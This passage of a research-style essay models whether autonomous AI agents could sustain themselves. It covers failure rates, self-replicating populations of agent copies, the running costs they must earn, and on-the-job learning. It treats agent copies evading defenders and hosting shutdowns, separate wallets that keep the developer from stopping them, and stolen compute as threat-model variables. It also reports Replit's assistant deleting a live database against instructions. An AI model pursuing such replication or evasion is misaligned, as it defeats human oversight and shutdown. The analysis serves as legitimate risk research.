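The hazard, or the rate at which still-running agents fail, can fall over the course of a task even if no individual agent becomes less likely to fail. If agents did become less likely to fail after the early part of a job, that would be encouraging for anyone who expects them to run for months.

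Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The average success rate is then 55% on two-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, set to match the 55% rate on two-hour tasks, the success rate would be 30% on four-hour tasks and 9% on eight-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because most successes on longer tasks come from easy tasks, although it is constant within each task.

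Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the shapes METR and Hamilton used cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely they are measured. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. If it is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar two-hour task. So the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should be half the length at which one run does. The ratio of the longer length to the shorter would be more than two if the hazard fell during a task, and less than two if it rose.

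In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the gap was clearly larger than twofold. For the five strongest models in METR's original release, including GPT-5, it was clearly smaller, which counts against a falling hazard. The result was less stable in the newer release. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear effect. These tests assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. A gap below twofold could also arise if a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as difficult for an agent.

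METR's curves don't show that agents become more reliable after a good start. To test this, researchers would need to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### Which failures an agent can retry

Agents can recover from many failures, but the formula $p^n$ treats every failure as final. If a web page fails to load, the agent can try again. An agent that noticed every failed step and could repeat it as many times as needed would finish a long job even if each step worked only some of the time.

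An agent can recover from a failed step only if it notices the failure. Suppose each step works 90% of the time, the agent retries every failure it notices, and any failure it misses ruins the job. In Kraishan's fault-injection tests, agents reacted to 91% of explicit errors and 59% of silent ones. An agent that noticed 91% of its failures would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time, while one that noticed 59% would finish about 1% of the time.

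Retries also can't undo a fatal failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A company with a good backup could restore the data, but the recipe agent could not because its backup was empty. Whether a mistake is fatal therefore depends partly on what the agent did weeks earlier. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, and treats the ability to recover as a separate measure.

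An agent might succeed at a step 60% of the time, fail harmlessly 39% of the time, and be destroyed 1% of the time. Even if it could retry after every harmless failure, it would get through 100 such steps only 19% of the time. Raising the success rate to 90% while keeping the fatal rate at 1% would increase this to 33%. Cutting the fatal rate to 0.1% while keeping the success rate at 60% would increase it to 85%. An ordinary benchmark would show a large improvement from the first change and almost none from the second.

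Retrying also doesn't help with systematic failures, because the agent fails the same way each time. Of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it completes 50% of all the tasks with one try and only about 66% with five. If it had a 50% chance on every task, five tries would be enough to complete 97%.

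An advantage of this pattern is that the agent can depend on the tasks it always completes. Five runs in a row would all succeed on about 34% of tasks, compared with 3% if each run were a coin toss. An agent that knew which tasks it could do might choose a business made up almost entirely of them. The recipe site may come close, since much of its work is routine, but the agent can't choose every obstacle it meets.

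### From one agent to a population

Even a very reliable agent stops eventually. If it has a 1% chance of a fatal failure each day, it has an even chance of lasting 69 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Cutting the daily risk to a tenth would only delay the failure. Agents can continue indefinitely only if they replace the copies they lose.

A standard model from population biology shows how often agents would have to succeed. Let $b$ be the number of working copies that each agent sets up per day, and let $d$ be the death rate, the chance per day that a given agent stops for good. An agent lasts $1/d$ days on average, so it sets up an average of $b/d$ copies before it stops, which is called the reproduction number. The population shrinks and eventually disappears if this number is below one, and tends to grow if it is above one, though bad luck can still end a growing population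 while it is small.

To find the chance $q$ that a population started by one agent dies out, consider what happens first. The founder stops before making a copy with probability $d/(b+d)$. Otherwise it makes a copy, and there are now two agents whose descendants must all disappear. If the two lines are independent, the chance of that is $q^2$, so

$$q = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,q^2$$

The solutions are $q = 1$ and $q = d/b$. When the reproduction number is above one, the second is the right one.

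Suppose each agent makes 0.5 attempts a day to set up a copy and 20% of the attempts work, so each agent makes $b = 0.1$ working copies a day. With a death rate of 5% a day, the reproduction number is 2, a line started by one agent has a 50% chance of dying out, and the expected population doubles every two weeks. With a death rate of 15% a day, the reproduction number is about 0.67, the line is certain to die out, and the expected population halves every two weeks.

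These figures assume that a failed attempt does the agent no harm. But a failed attempt might attract attention, for example by making a hosting company suspicious. The agents in this example make 0.4 failed attempts a day, so if one in ten of those gets an agent shut down, the death rate rises by 4 percentage points. The middle row of the table shows the effect on the first population.

| Death rate per day | Reproduction number | Chance of dying out, one founder | Chance of dying out, ten founders |
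|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 1.1 | 90% | 35% |
| 15% | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |

Starting with ten independent founders makes extinction much less likely when the reproduction number is well above one, because all ten lines would have to fail. When the number is below one, all the lines eventually die out anyway.

In the model, a population with a death rate of 5% grows if only a little more than 10% of its attempts to copy succeed. Rabanser and colleagues cite a much stricter standard from aviation, where the US regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A population of agents can tolerate far more losses than an airline can, provided the losses are independent and the survivors keep making replacements.

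### Failures that hit every copy

The losses probably wouldn't be independent. Copies of an agent have the same weights and usually the same scaffold, so they tend to have the same blind spots. If they all rely on one hosting company, a change in its rules can remove them all at once.

If something removes every copy at once, once a year on average, the population has at most a 37% chance of lasting one year and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. Starting with ten or ten thousand founders doesn't raise those limits. Neither does a high reproduction number, because such an event removes the whole population even when it is large and growing.

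Some shared causes of failure depend on how the agents are designed. Qu and colleagues compare copies that hold money in separate cryptocurrency wallets with copies that share one. The original developer can stop copies that share a wallet by withdrawing the funds, a danger that separate wallets remove. Copies could also use several hosting companies and more than one underlying model, but this makes each copy harder to set up, which may lower $b$, and the agent has to be competent in all of those settings.

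Agents might also help one another, which changes the model in the opposite direction. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) begins with a rule much like the one above. If agents act separately, a population grows only when an attempt's success rate exceeds $\mu/\kappa$, where $\mu$ is the share of agents lost in the time an attempt takes and $\kappa$ is the number of new agents that each existing agent gains from a success. Losses include agents that run out of money for computing. A copy of the weights counts as a new agent only if it is an active system that can help add more.

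They then suppose that agents work together on each attempt, so larger groups succeed more often. This creates a minimum population, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. In one illustration, 16 agents succeed on 10% of attempts but would have to succeed on 20% to replace their losses. If each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%, the minimum is roughly 463 agents. An evaluator who tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

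Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that current agents are near such a threshold. The result depends on the strong assumptions that a joint success provides enough new computing power for the whole group to expand in proportion to its size, and that a larger group is no easier to detect. They acknowledge that larger populations might suffer heavier losses, which could raise the threshold or remove it. A large group would also gain nothing from cooperation if every member failed at the same step.

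### Paying for failed attempts

So far the agents have paid nothing to stay alive. An agent that rents its computers also has to earn enough to cover its costs, and Qu and colleagues write this condition as

$$E[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. They add that for a population to persist, agents must also start new copies faster than others can take them down, that is, have a reproduction number above one.

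Because of the last cost, an agent can run out of money through harmless failures if there are enough of them. Suppose a freelance job pays $20 and each attempt costs the agent $3. At a 10% success rate, the agent earns an average of $2 per attempt and so loses $1. It needs a 15% success rate to break even. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. At that rate, an attempt at a $20 job would have to cost less than 50 cents for the agent to make money. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the calculation still applies.

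Some work needs little skill. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by the person who built it. They also cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a model from a Chinese company. At that price, running the agent nonstop for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 before other expenses.

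That surplus limits how fast a population can grow. If a new copy needs $200 for its first server and a small reserve, each agent can afford one about every six weeks, or 0.023 copies a day. For the population to grow, the death rate would then have to stay below 2.3% a day, even if every attempt to copy succeeded. Each agent would probably also earn less if thousands of them published similar blogs.

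An agent whose income only matches its costs on average will eventually have a run of bad weeks that its limited reserve can't pay for. To survive, it needs a surplus to build up savings, just as the population needs a reproduction number above one.

In response to doubts about income, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. That seems right. An agent that stole its computing power, as the Toronto group's agent did, would have lower bills but probably a higher death rate.

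### How consistent current models are

Models now rarely get easy questions wrong, but they don't get them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 86%, with individual scores from about 81% to 92%. The weakest models' scores fell much further.

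The drop is smaller than random errors would produce. Even two tries at each of four variants require eight correct answers, and a model that is right 97% of the time would get all eight right only 78% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, as GPT-5's failures did on METR's tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

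Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused at least one of five models to fail, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions. The test also used single questions and no tools, whereas an agent often has a chance to catch its mistake at the next step. But the clustering matters for agents that use websites, because copies of the same model would tend to misread the same pages.

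Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried every task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

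They use twelve measures in four groups: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety, which here means how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Accuracy improved greatly over two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Most models coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which an agent has to do before it can retry them. In customer service, recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The payment company could close the recipe agent's account over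 that mistake.

The lack of overall progress in reliability doesn't show that agents are no closer to sustaining themselves, because the score for consistent outcomes can fall when a model improves. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, that score is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, just like one that always succeeds. A better model that solves the same task four times in five scores only 0.36. This makes sense for a company that needs to know what its agent will do. But an agent on its own would be much better off succeeding four times in five than always failing, as long as the failures did no lasting damage.

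The group leaves safety out of its overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. It reports violations and their severity separately, and serious ones were rare in the newest models. But 26 customer-service tasks are too few to measure a fatal failure that happens once in several thousand actions. Ye and colleagues found a related problem with averages in *Claw-Eval*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average score but Claude Opus 4.6 most often succeeded on all three tries.

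### Why both camps can cite the same success rate

Someone who expects self-sustaining agents soon can point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks would complete 99.9% if it had three tries at each. This assumes that failures are random, harmless and easy to notice. A sceptic can point out that the same agent has about a 0.003% chance of completing 100 such tasks in a row, though this calculation assumes that any one failure ends the run.

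Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with this success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system, because no person checks its work before it takes effect. That rule suits a company whose customers are harmed by mistakes, but survival is a different standard. An agent could give one customer in ten a bad shopping list and still pay its bills, or it could serve every customer perfectly and lose its only account over one mistaken refund.

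Whether agents can sustain themselves therefore depends on how often they suffer failures that nobody can undo, compared with how quickly they replace their losses. Existing tests provide much more evidence about replacement. The replication experiments measured how often an attempt to copy succeeds, but not how long a copy would survive if it had to evade defenders or pay rent.

Engineers know how to make many fatal failures less common, using measures such as spending limits, tested backups and a second account at another host. An agent could set these up itself if it thought of them in time. Failures that hit every copy are harder to prevent. Better models should make them less frequent, but copies that run on the same weights are likely to fail at the same obstacles.

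## Learning on the job

Copies of an agent that all fail at the same obstacle could still recover if one found a way past it and what it learned was retained. People learn this way throughout their working lives, but a deployed model normally doesn't because its weights stay fixed.

### What an agent keeps from its work

An agent learns as it works, but what it learns goes into its context or its notes, not its weights. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the difference to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said a model retains only "a hazy recollection" of what it read in training, while text in its context is directly available, like a person's working memory. Patel roughly estimated the difference for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Training stored about 0.07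 bits in the weights for each token the model read, while each token in its context takes up about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much.

### Why more training is not a simple fix

A developer could keep training the model on data from its work. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. *Continual Learning Exam*, a 2026 benchmark, traces the discovery of this problem to research from 1989.

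Even a model with two weights can get worse at a task it has learned when it is trained on a new case. Suppose the model predicts how many days a payment takes to reach the recipe site's account. It uses $w_1$ for every payment and adds $w_2$ if the payment comes from abroad. At first $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$, and domestic payments do take two days. Then the first foreign payment takes six days instead of the predicted two. Ordinary training changes both weights equally, because the prediction for a foreign payment is their sum, so a step big enough to remove the error adds 2 to each. The model now correctly predicts six days for a foreign payment, but it predicts four days instead of two for a domestic one.

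Training on both kinds of payment together would have given $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 4$, which is right for both. Companies rely on a similar remedy. Khurram Javed, who founded the startup Oak Lab with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that updating a whole model on a single example degrades its earlier knowledge. Cursor, which makes coding tools, therefore collects data from many users before it updates its autocomplete model. An agent on its own has one stream of experience and usually lacks the data it was trained on.

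An agent learning on the job also has few examples of any one task and often no clear score. In Karpathy's description of reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem, and training then reinforces every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the mistaken steps. This works tolerably well when attempts are easy to repeat and somebody knows the answer. The recipe agent can't answer the same complaint a hundred times, and nobody can tell it which reply was right.

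### The argument that the limitation is deep

The most widely discussed version comes from an essay that Patel (2025) published in June of that year. His argument has five steps:

1. People are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements.
2. Models don't improve this way, and whatever a user teaches one disappears when the session ends.
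3. Written instructions can't make up for this, because much of what people learn through practice doesn't survive being put into words.
4. Reinforcement learning can't either, because somebody would have to build a practice environment for each small part of a job.
5. Nobody has an obvious way to add continuous learning to models of the present kind.

After spending perhaps a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast, Patel concluded that models might do many parts of a job fairly well and still be unable to work as employees. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and then improved, because by then it had his rewrites to work from. The improvement did not carry over to the next session.

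For the third step, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each gets one attempt, and after the first mistake the teacher sends that student away and writes instructions for the next. No student would learn to play this way. He says something similar happened when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarised a long session. It later undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

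The saxophone example is persuasive for physical skills, but most of the recipe agent's work is text and code, and Patel himself thinks summaries are less brittle in software than elsewhere. The first step also looks weaker than it did in 2025, because agents have since become far more useful even though their weights still don't change on the job. Karpathy's experience is good evidence of this because in 2025 he had complained that coding agents kept misunderstanding his work. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy said in 2026 that the models had crossed a threshold the previous December and that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one.

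Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, bases his argument on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation. However much training it has had, an agent must keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Sutton also told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that learning requires a goal and feedback from the world. In his view, language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, and they don't change when something unexpected happens.

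Patel objected that models do change course within a context, for example when one notices halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong. Sutton did not accept this as learning, and he repeated the point in 2026: "Their weights never change." Part of this disagreement is about what "learning" means. If an agent reads an error message, writes down a rule and avoids the error from then on, its behaviour has shown a lasting improvement. Sutton also wants the agent to keep forming new concepts, as a model does during its original training, and notes don't obviously provide that.

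Karpathy's diagnosis is closer to Patel's, but he is more hopeful. He compares a model's context to what a person accumulates during a day. He suggests that the brain distils some of this into lasting changes during sleep, and that models have no equivalent. He doubted that the ability would emerge if companies ran reinforcement learning over many sessions at once, but he called the remaining problems tractable, though difficult. In May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that runs the first and largest stage of training, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported.

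None of the three thinks the problem is permanent. Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But Javed says developers couldn't apply the cure to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. If he is right, the limitation in current models is deep, because removing it requires a new training method.

### Three replies

One reply is that notes and longer contexts will do most of what people want from learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that newer models use their memories better and predicts that this will make such methods quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, treated any note at the start of its context as important, even an irrelevant one about an apple, which Claude ignored. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressed a similar view in August 2025, saying that continual learning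 may be "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Another reply is that the developer can do the learning centrally. Responding to Patel's essay, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, described companies adding a round of training every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data from real jobs. Each model would stay fixed between updates, but a user might hardly notice. Patel sees the attraction, since a model that combined what all its copies had learned would in effect be learning every job at once. Javed objects that an individual user has to compete with everyone else over what the shared model learns.

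The last reply is that agents could train themselves. Patel had considered a model that invents practice problems from a user's feedback and trains on them, but thought this sounded "really hard". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that people also learn largely by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each adjustment, but he regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He thought an automated training loop could probably have handled Patel's podcast tasks already, but that no company had turned one into an easy-to-use product.

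In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if a model that learned like a person were close. That is a fair point about what companies expected at the time, but it doesn't show that the skills are useless as a starting point. People also learn a new finance job faster if they already know Excel. Patel expected companies to make partial progress first, much as models' ability to learn from their context improved gradually after 2020.

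### How the proposals work

External memory lets an agent learn without changing its model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a typical version called Spark. When an episode of work ends, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It stores the rule with a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation. In later episodes, the agent searches the store when it decides it needs to, and afterwards reports whether the rule helped. The store uses these reports to rank its rules. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a second, slower loop in which the agent also adjusts how it manages its memory, based on how well its tasks go.

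Some developers are changing the network so that it can handle a much longer history. A standard model keeps data for every token in its context, so it needs more memory as the history grows. The investment firm a16z describes models that combine the standard design with layers whose memory has a fixed size. The aim is to keep an agent coherent for about 20,000 steps instead of 20.

Other proposals do change the weights. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights to predict the text it is currently reading, so that the text still influences the model after leaving its context. TT-SI, a system mentioned in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), picks out cases the agent was unsure about, generates similar examples and trains on those. Karpathy suggests giving each user a small set of extra weights (a LoRA) and leaving the main network unchanged. Engram, a startup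 whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, plans to train a team's knowledge into the weights, so that the model has as much knowledge of a company as an employee who has worked there for several years.

Sutton proposes to prevent forgetting by giving each weight its own step size, which the network learns along with the weights. In the payment example, the model would have learned to change $w_1$ very little and $w_2$ a lot. The six-day payment would then have moved the weights to about 2 and 4 without using any old examples. His second method, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Ordinary training then shows which of the new units are useful.

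Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues published in 2025, applies a related idea to whole parts of a network. It treats the network as several learning processes, one inside another, that update at different rates. The fast parts can adapt to new information while the slow ones retain older knowledge.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

A high score on a series of tasks can come from a good model that learns nothing. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once without. They report the share of the possible improvement that memory provided:

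$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

An agent that averages 40 points without memory and 55 with it, out of a possible 100, has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. Its gain was 18.2% when it had to maintain its own notepad instead. GPT-5.4 also did worse with the notepad (7.8%) than with its full history (20.1%), although a memory system called Mem0 matched the full history. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most to run and had a gain of only 8.6%.

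One of the six tasks resembles what an agent on its own would face. The agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

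Li and colleagues tested newer models on 20 text games with rules that could not have appeared in any model's training data. In one game, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Players got five attempts at each game except the hardest, where they got ten. The table gives scores on a common scale, and its last column shows how much the average score rose from the first two or three attempts to the last two or three.

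| Player | Best attempt | Average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |

The human row combines the top scorer in each game from groups of 21 to 30 college students, so it sets a high standard. The leading agents improved about as much as these students and had higher averages, even though the agents' weights were fixed. Without memory, Opus 5 did not improve at all. The leading agents' gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't learn on the job, at least over ten attempts.

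People still had the highest peak performance, apparently because they explored more. After doing badly, the top human players set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked. In a game about making gems, one agent wrote a rule against trying many combinations after a single one failed, and the rule excluded one that would have succeeded.

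Mistakes of this kind are a reason to keep the original records as well as the lessons. With the model Kimi K3, giving the agent its complete history beat every method that condensed the history into rules or workflows. With Opus 5, the results were mixed. With both models, the agent did better still in OpenCode, a coding scaffold with file tools that lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback. An agent that runs for a year can't fit its whole history into its context, but it could keep the logs on disk and search them.

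Li and colleagues also compared games that stayed the same with versions that changed the characters or layout but kept the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same but only 2.2 when it changed, because it tested each new character's preferences from scratch. Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. The ability to apply a lesson to a new situation therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model, which suggests that the gap is an engineering problem.

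*Continual Learning Exam* looks more discouraging, but its results are weak evidence about learning. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. However, the benchmark has no comparison run in which the agent loses its memory, and a failure at any level ends the task. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels. After passing a level, it passed the next between 66% and 85% of the time, with no steady decline. Having to pass five levels in a row at these rates mostly explains the low completion rate. The grading is also strict, because the agent has to meet every criterion in a level, and a level has about 27 on average. The automatic grader agreed with people on 97% of individual criteria, so if its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one criterion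 in more than half of all submissions.

Tablan and colleagues had agents attempt 97 customer-service tasks for a bank four times each. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory. The second result is less impressive because the agent was retrying the same task after, in effect, seeing the answer. The researchers were also testing their own company's product, with feedback that was never wrong.

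None of these four benchmarks tested a system that changes its weights as it works. They show how much a system can learn from notes and context, but not whether the methods that Sutton and Karpathy want would do better.

### What agents would need without a developer

A self-sustaining agent would lose the benefit of central learning. A company's weekly update reaches its customers but wouldn't reach copies running on rented or stolen machines outside the company's control. Meanwhile, hosting companies, payment services and security teams would keep changing their systems, sometimes in response to the agents. Sutton's big world argument applies especially to these copies, since they would increasingly face conditions that arose after their training ended.

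Some of these changes only require the agent to adapt a plan. If the recipe site's host moves its billing page or retires a type of server, the agent can read the new instructions, try them and write down what worked. Notes are enough for this, and the game results suggest that the best models are already good at it. The main danger is an outdated note. An agent could reduce that risk by dating its notes and rechecking them whenever a familiar step fails, but the database test shows that agents don't reliably give up a belief even after negative feedback.

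Acquiring a skill is harder, and whether notes suffice depends on the skill. The recipe agent could describe the "tbsp" fault in a few lines, or write a program that corrects it the same way every time and needs no rereading. Other skills are harder to write down. Visual perception caused most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found on easy questions, and a note to look at a web page twice doesn't help an agent see it any better. People probably also learn more from practice than from instructions about which explanation a suspicious account manager would believe.

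The agent would have to supply its own feedback as well. It often can, for example by checking whether a payment arrived. But agents often miss silent faults, and an agent that believes an empty backup succeeded will write itself a rule to keep making backups that way. Copies of the agent could pool their notes, as the small models in Anthropic's replication tests did with some success, and learn from far more experience than any one copy has. But a false rule would then reach every copy too, which adds another way for all of them to fail together.

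Notes can't improve the model itself. If the copies are too weak at perception or planning to get past a new defence, they need different weights. An agent with an open-weight model could try to train it further. It could keep the original weights and go back to them if the new ones did worse, which would limit the harm from forgetting. It would still have to pay for the computing, collect enough examples and find a trustworthy way to score its performance.

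Switching to a better open-weight model would usually be easier, as long as companies keep publishing them. Like installing a free update to the server's software, this hardly counts as human help. The agent might even keep much of what it had learned. Tablan and colleagues gave each of two models the rules the other had written, with no further learning. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with rules from Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 7 with rules from Mistral. Tablan and colleagues also cite an earlier study, MemCollab, in which a model performed worse with another model's notes than with none, so an agent would be wise to test its notes on the new model before deleting the old one.

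## Judgment when the problem is new

Notes from past work help an agent less when a problem is unlike any it has seen. It then has to rely on judgment, which here means choosing well when success is ill-defined, feedback is slow, or the situation is unlike the tasks the model trained on.

These difficulties can occur separately. A maze with strange rules is unfamiliar, but a player knows at once when they have got out. Setting the recipe site's subscription price is an ordinary business decision, but the agent may wait months to learn whether it chose well. When the payment company freezes the account and asks for proof of identity from an owner who doesn't exist, the agent faces all the difficulties at once. Most tests cover only one or two, so a result on one kind of test may reveal little about how an agent handles the rest.

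### What training on checkable tasks might teach

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks that a program can't check quickly. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

Slow feedback is a problem even when success is easy to define. Suppose one way of setting prices raises profits 60% of the time and another does so 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need results from nearly 400 decisions made each way. If each result took a minute, a few computers could collect them in an afternoon. An agent that changed its prices once a quarter would need almost 200 years. Reinforcement learning has to find the better behaviour amid the same noise, even though it doesn't run significance tests. A developer can speed this up with simulated customers, as long as the simulated customers behave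 like real ones.

When success is not clearly defined, a developer can have people or another model grade the attempts. Training then rewards whatever impresses the grader. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out that a more powerful model may have worse judgment if its developer trained it more aggressively to please users. They add that safety training could make a model less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

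Some evidence suggests that progress has been uneven in the way this argument predicts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress on another measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. Models take that test without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed a change.

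Verifiability may not be the whole explanation. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of METR's test runs to examine several hypotheses about why agents are much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The author attributes this mostly to the method and the data. An effect of verifiability would also be hard to detect in METR's time-horizon tasks, because METR chose tasks that a program can grade.

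Training on verifiable tasks could still improve judgment by teaching general habits. An agent that repairs servers in training will score better if it reads the log before changing anything, tests its guess with a small experiment, and drops the guess if the result contradicts it. An agent with a frozen account could apply the same habits by reading the terms of service, asking the payment company why the account was frozen, and not basing its plan on an untested assumption.

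But these habits help less when the agent has to weigh arguments, such as whether a business plan is sound, than when it can run an experiment. Cooper and colleagues found that models with better general abilities tended to be better judges of arguments, but that letting a model reason at length before answering typically made no difference. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so this may not hold for later reasoning models.

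### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America describes two of the update's tasks that required judgment.

For one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs, which no program can do well. A good designer has to anticipate problems that might only appear after weeks of work. For example, a test of whether agents can run a business might look sensible on paper but turn out to measure how well they cope with a slow web page.

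METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, yet METR described newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a competent proposal can clear it even when METR wouldn't want to run the evaluation. Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar was, so the safest reading is that the designs improved noticeably within a year but METR's staff still had no use for them.

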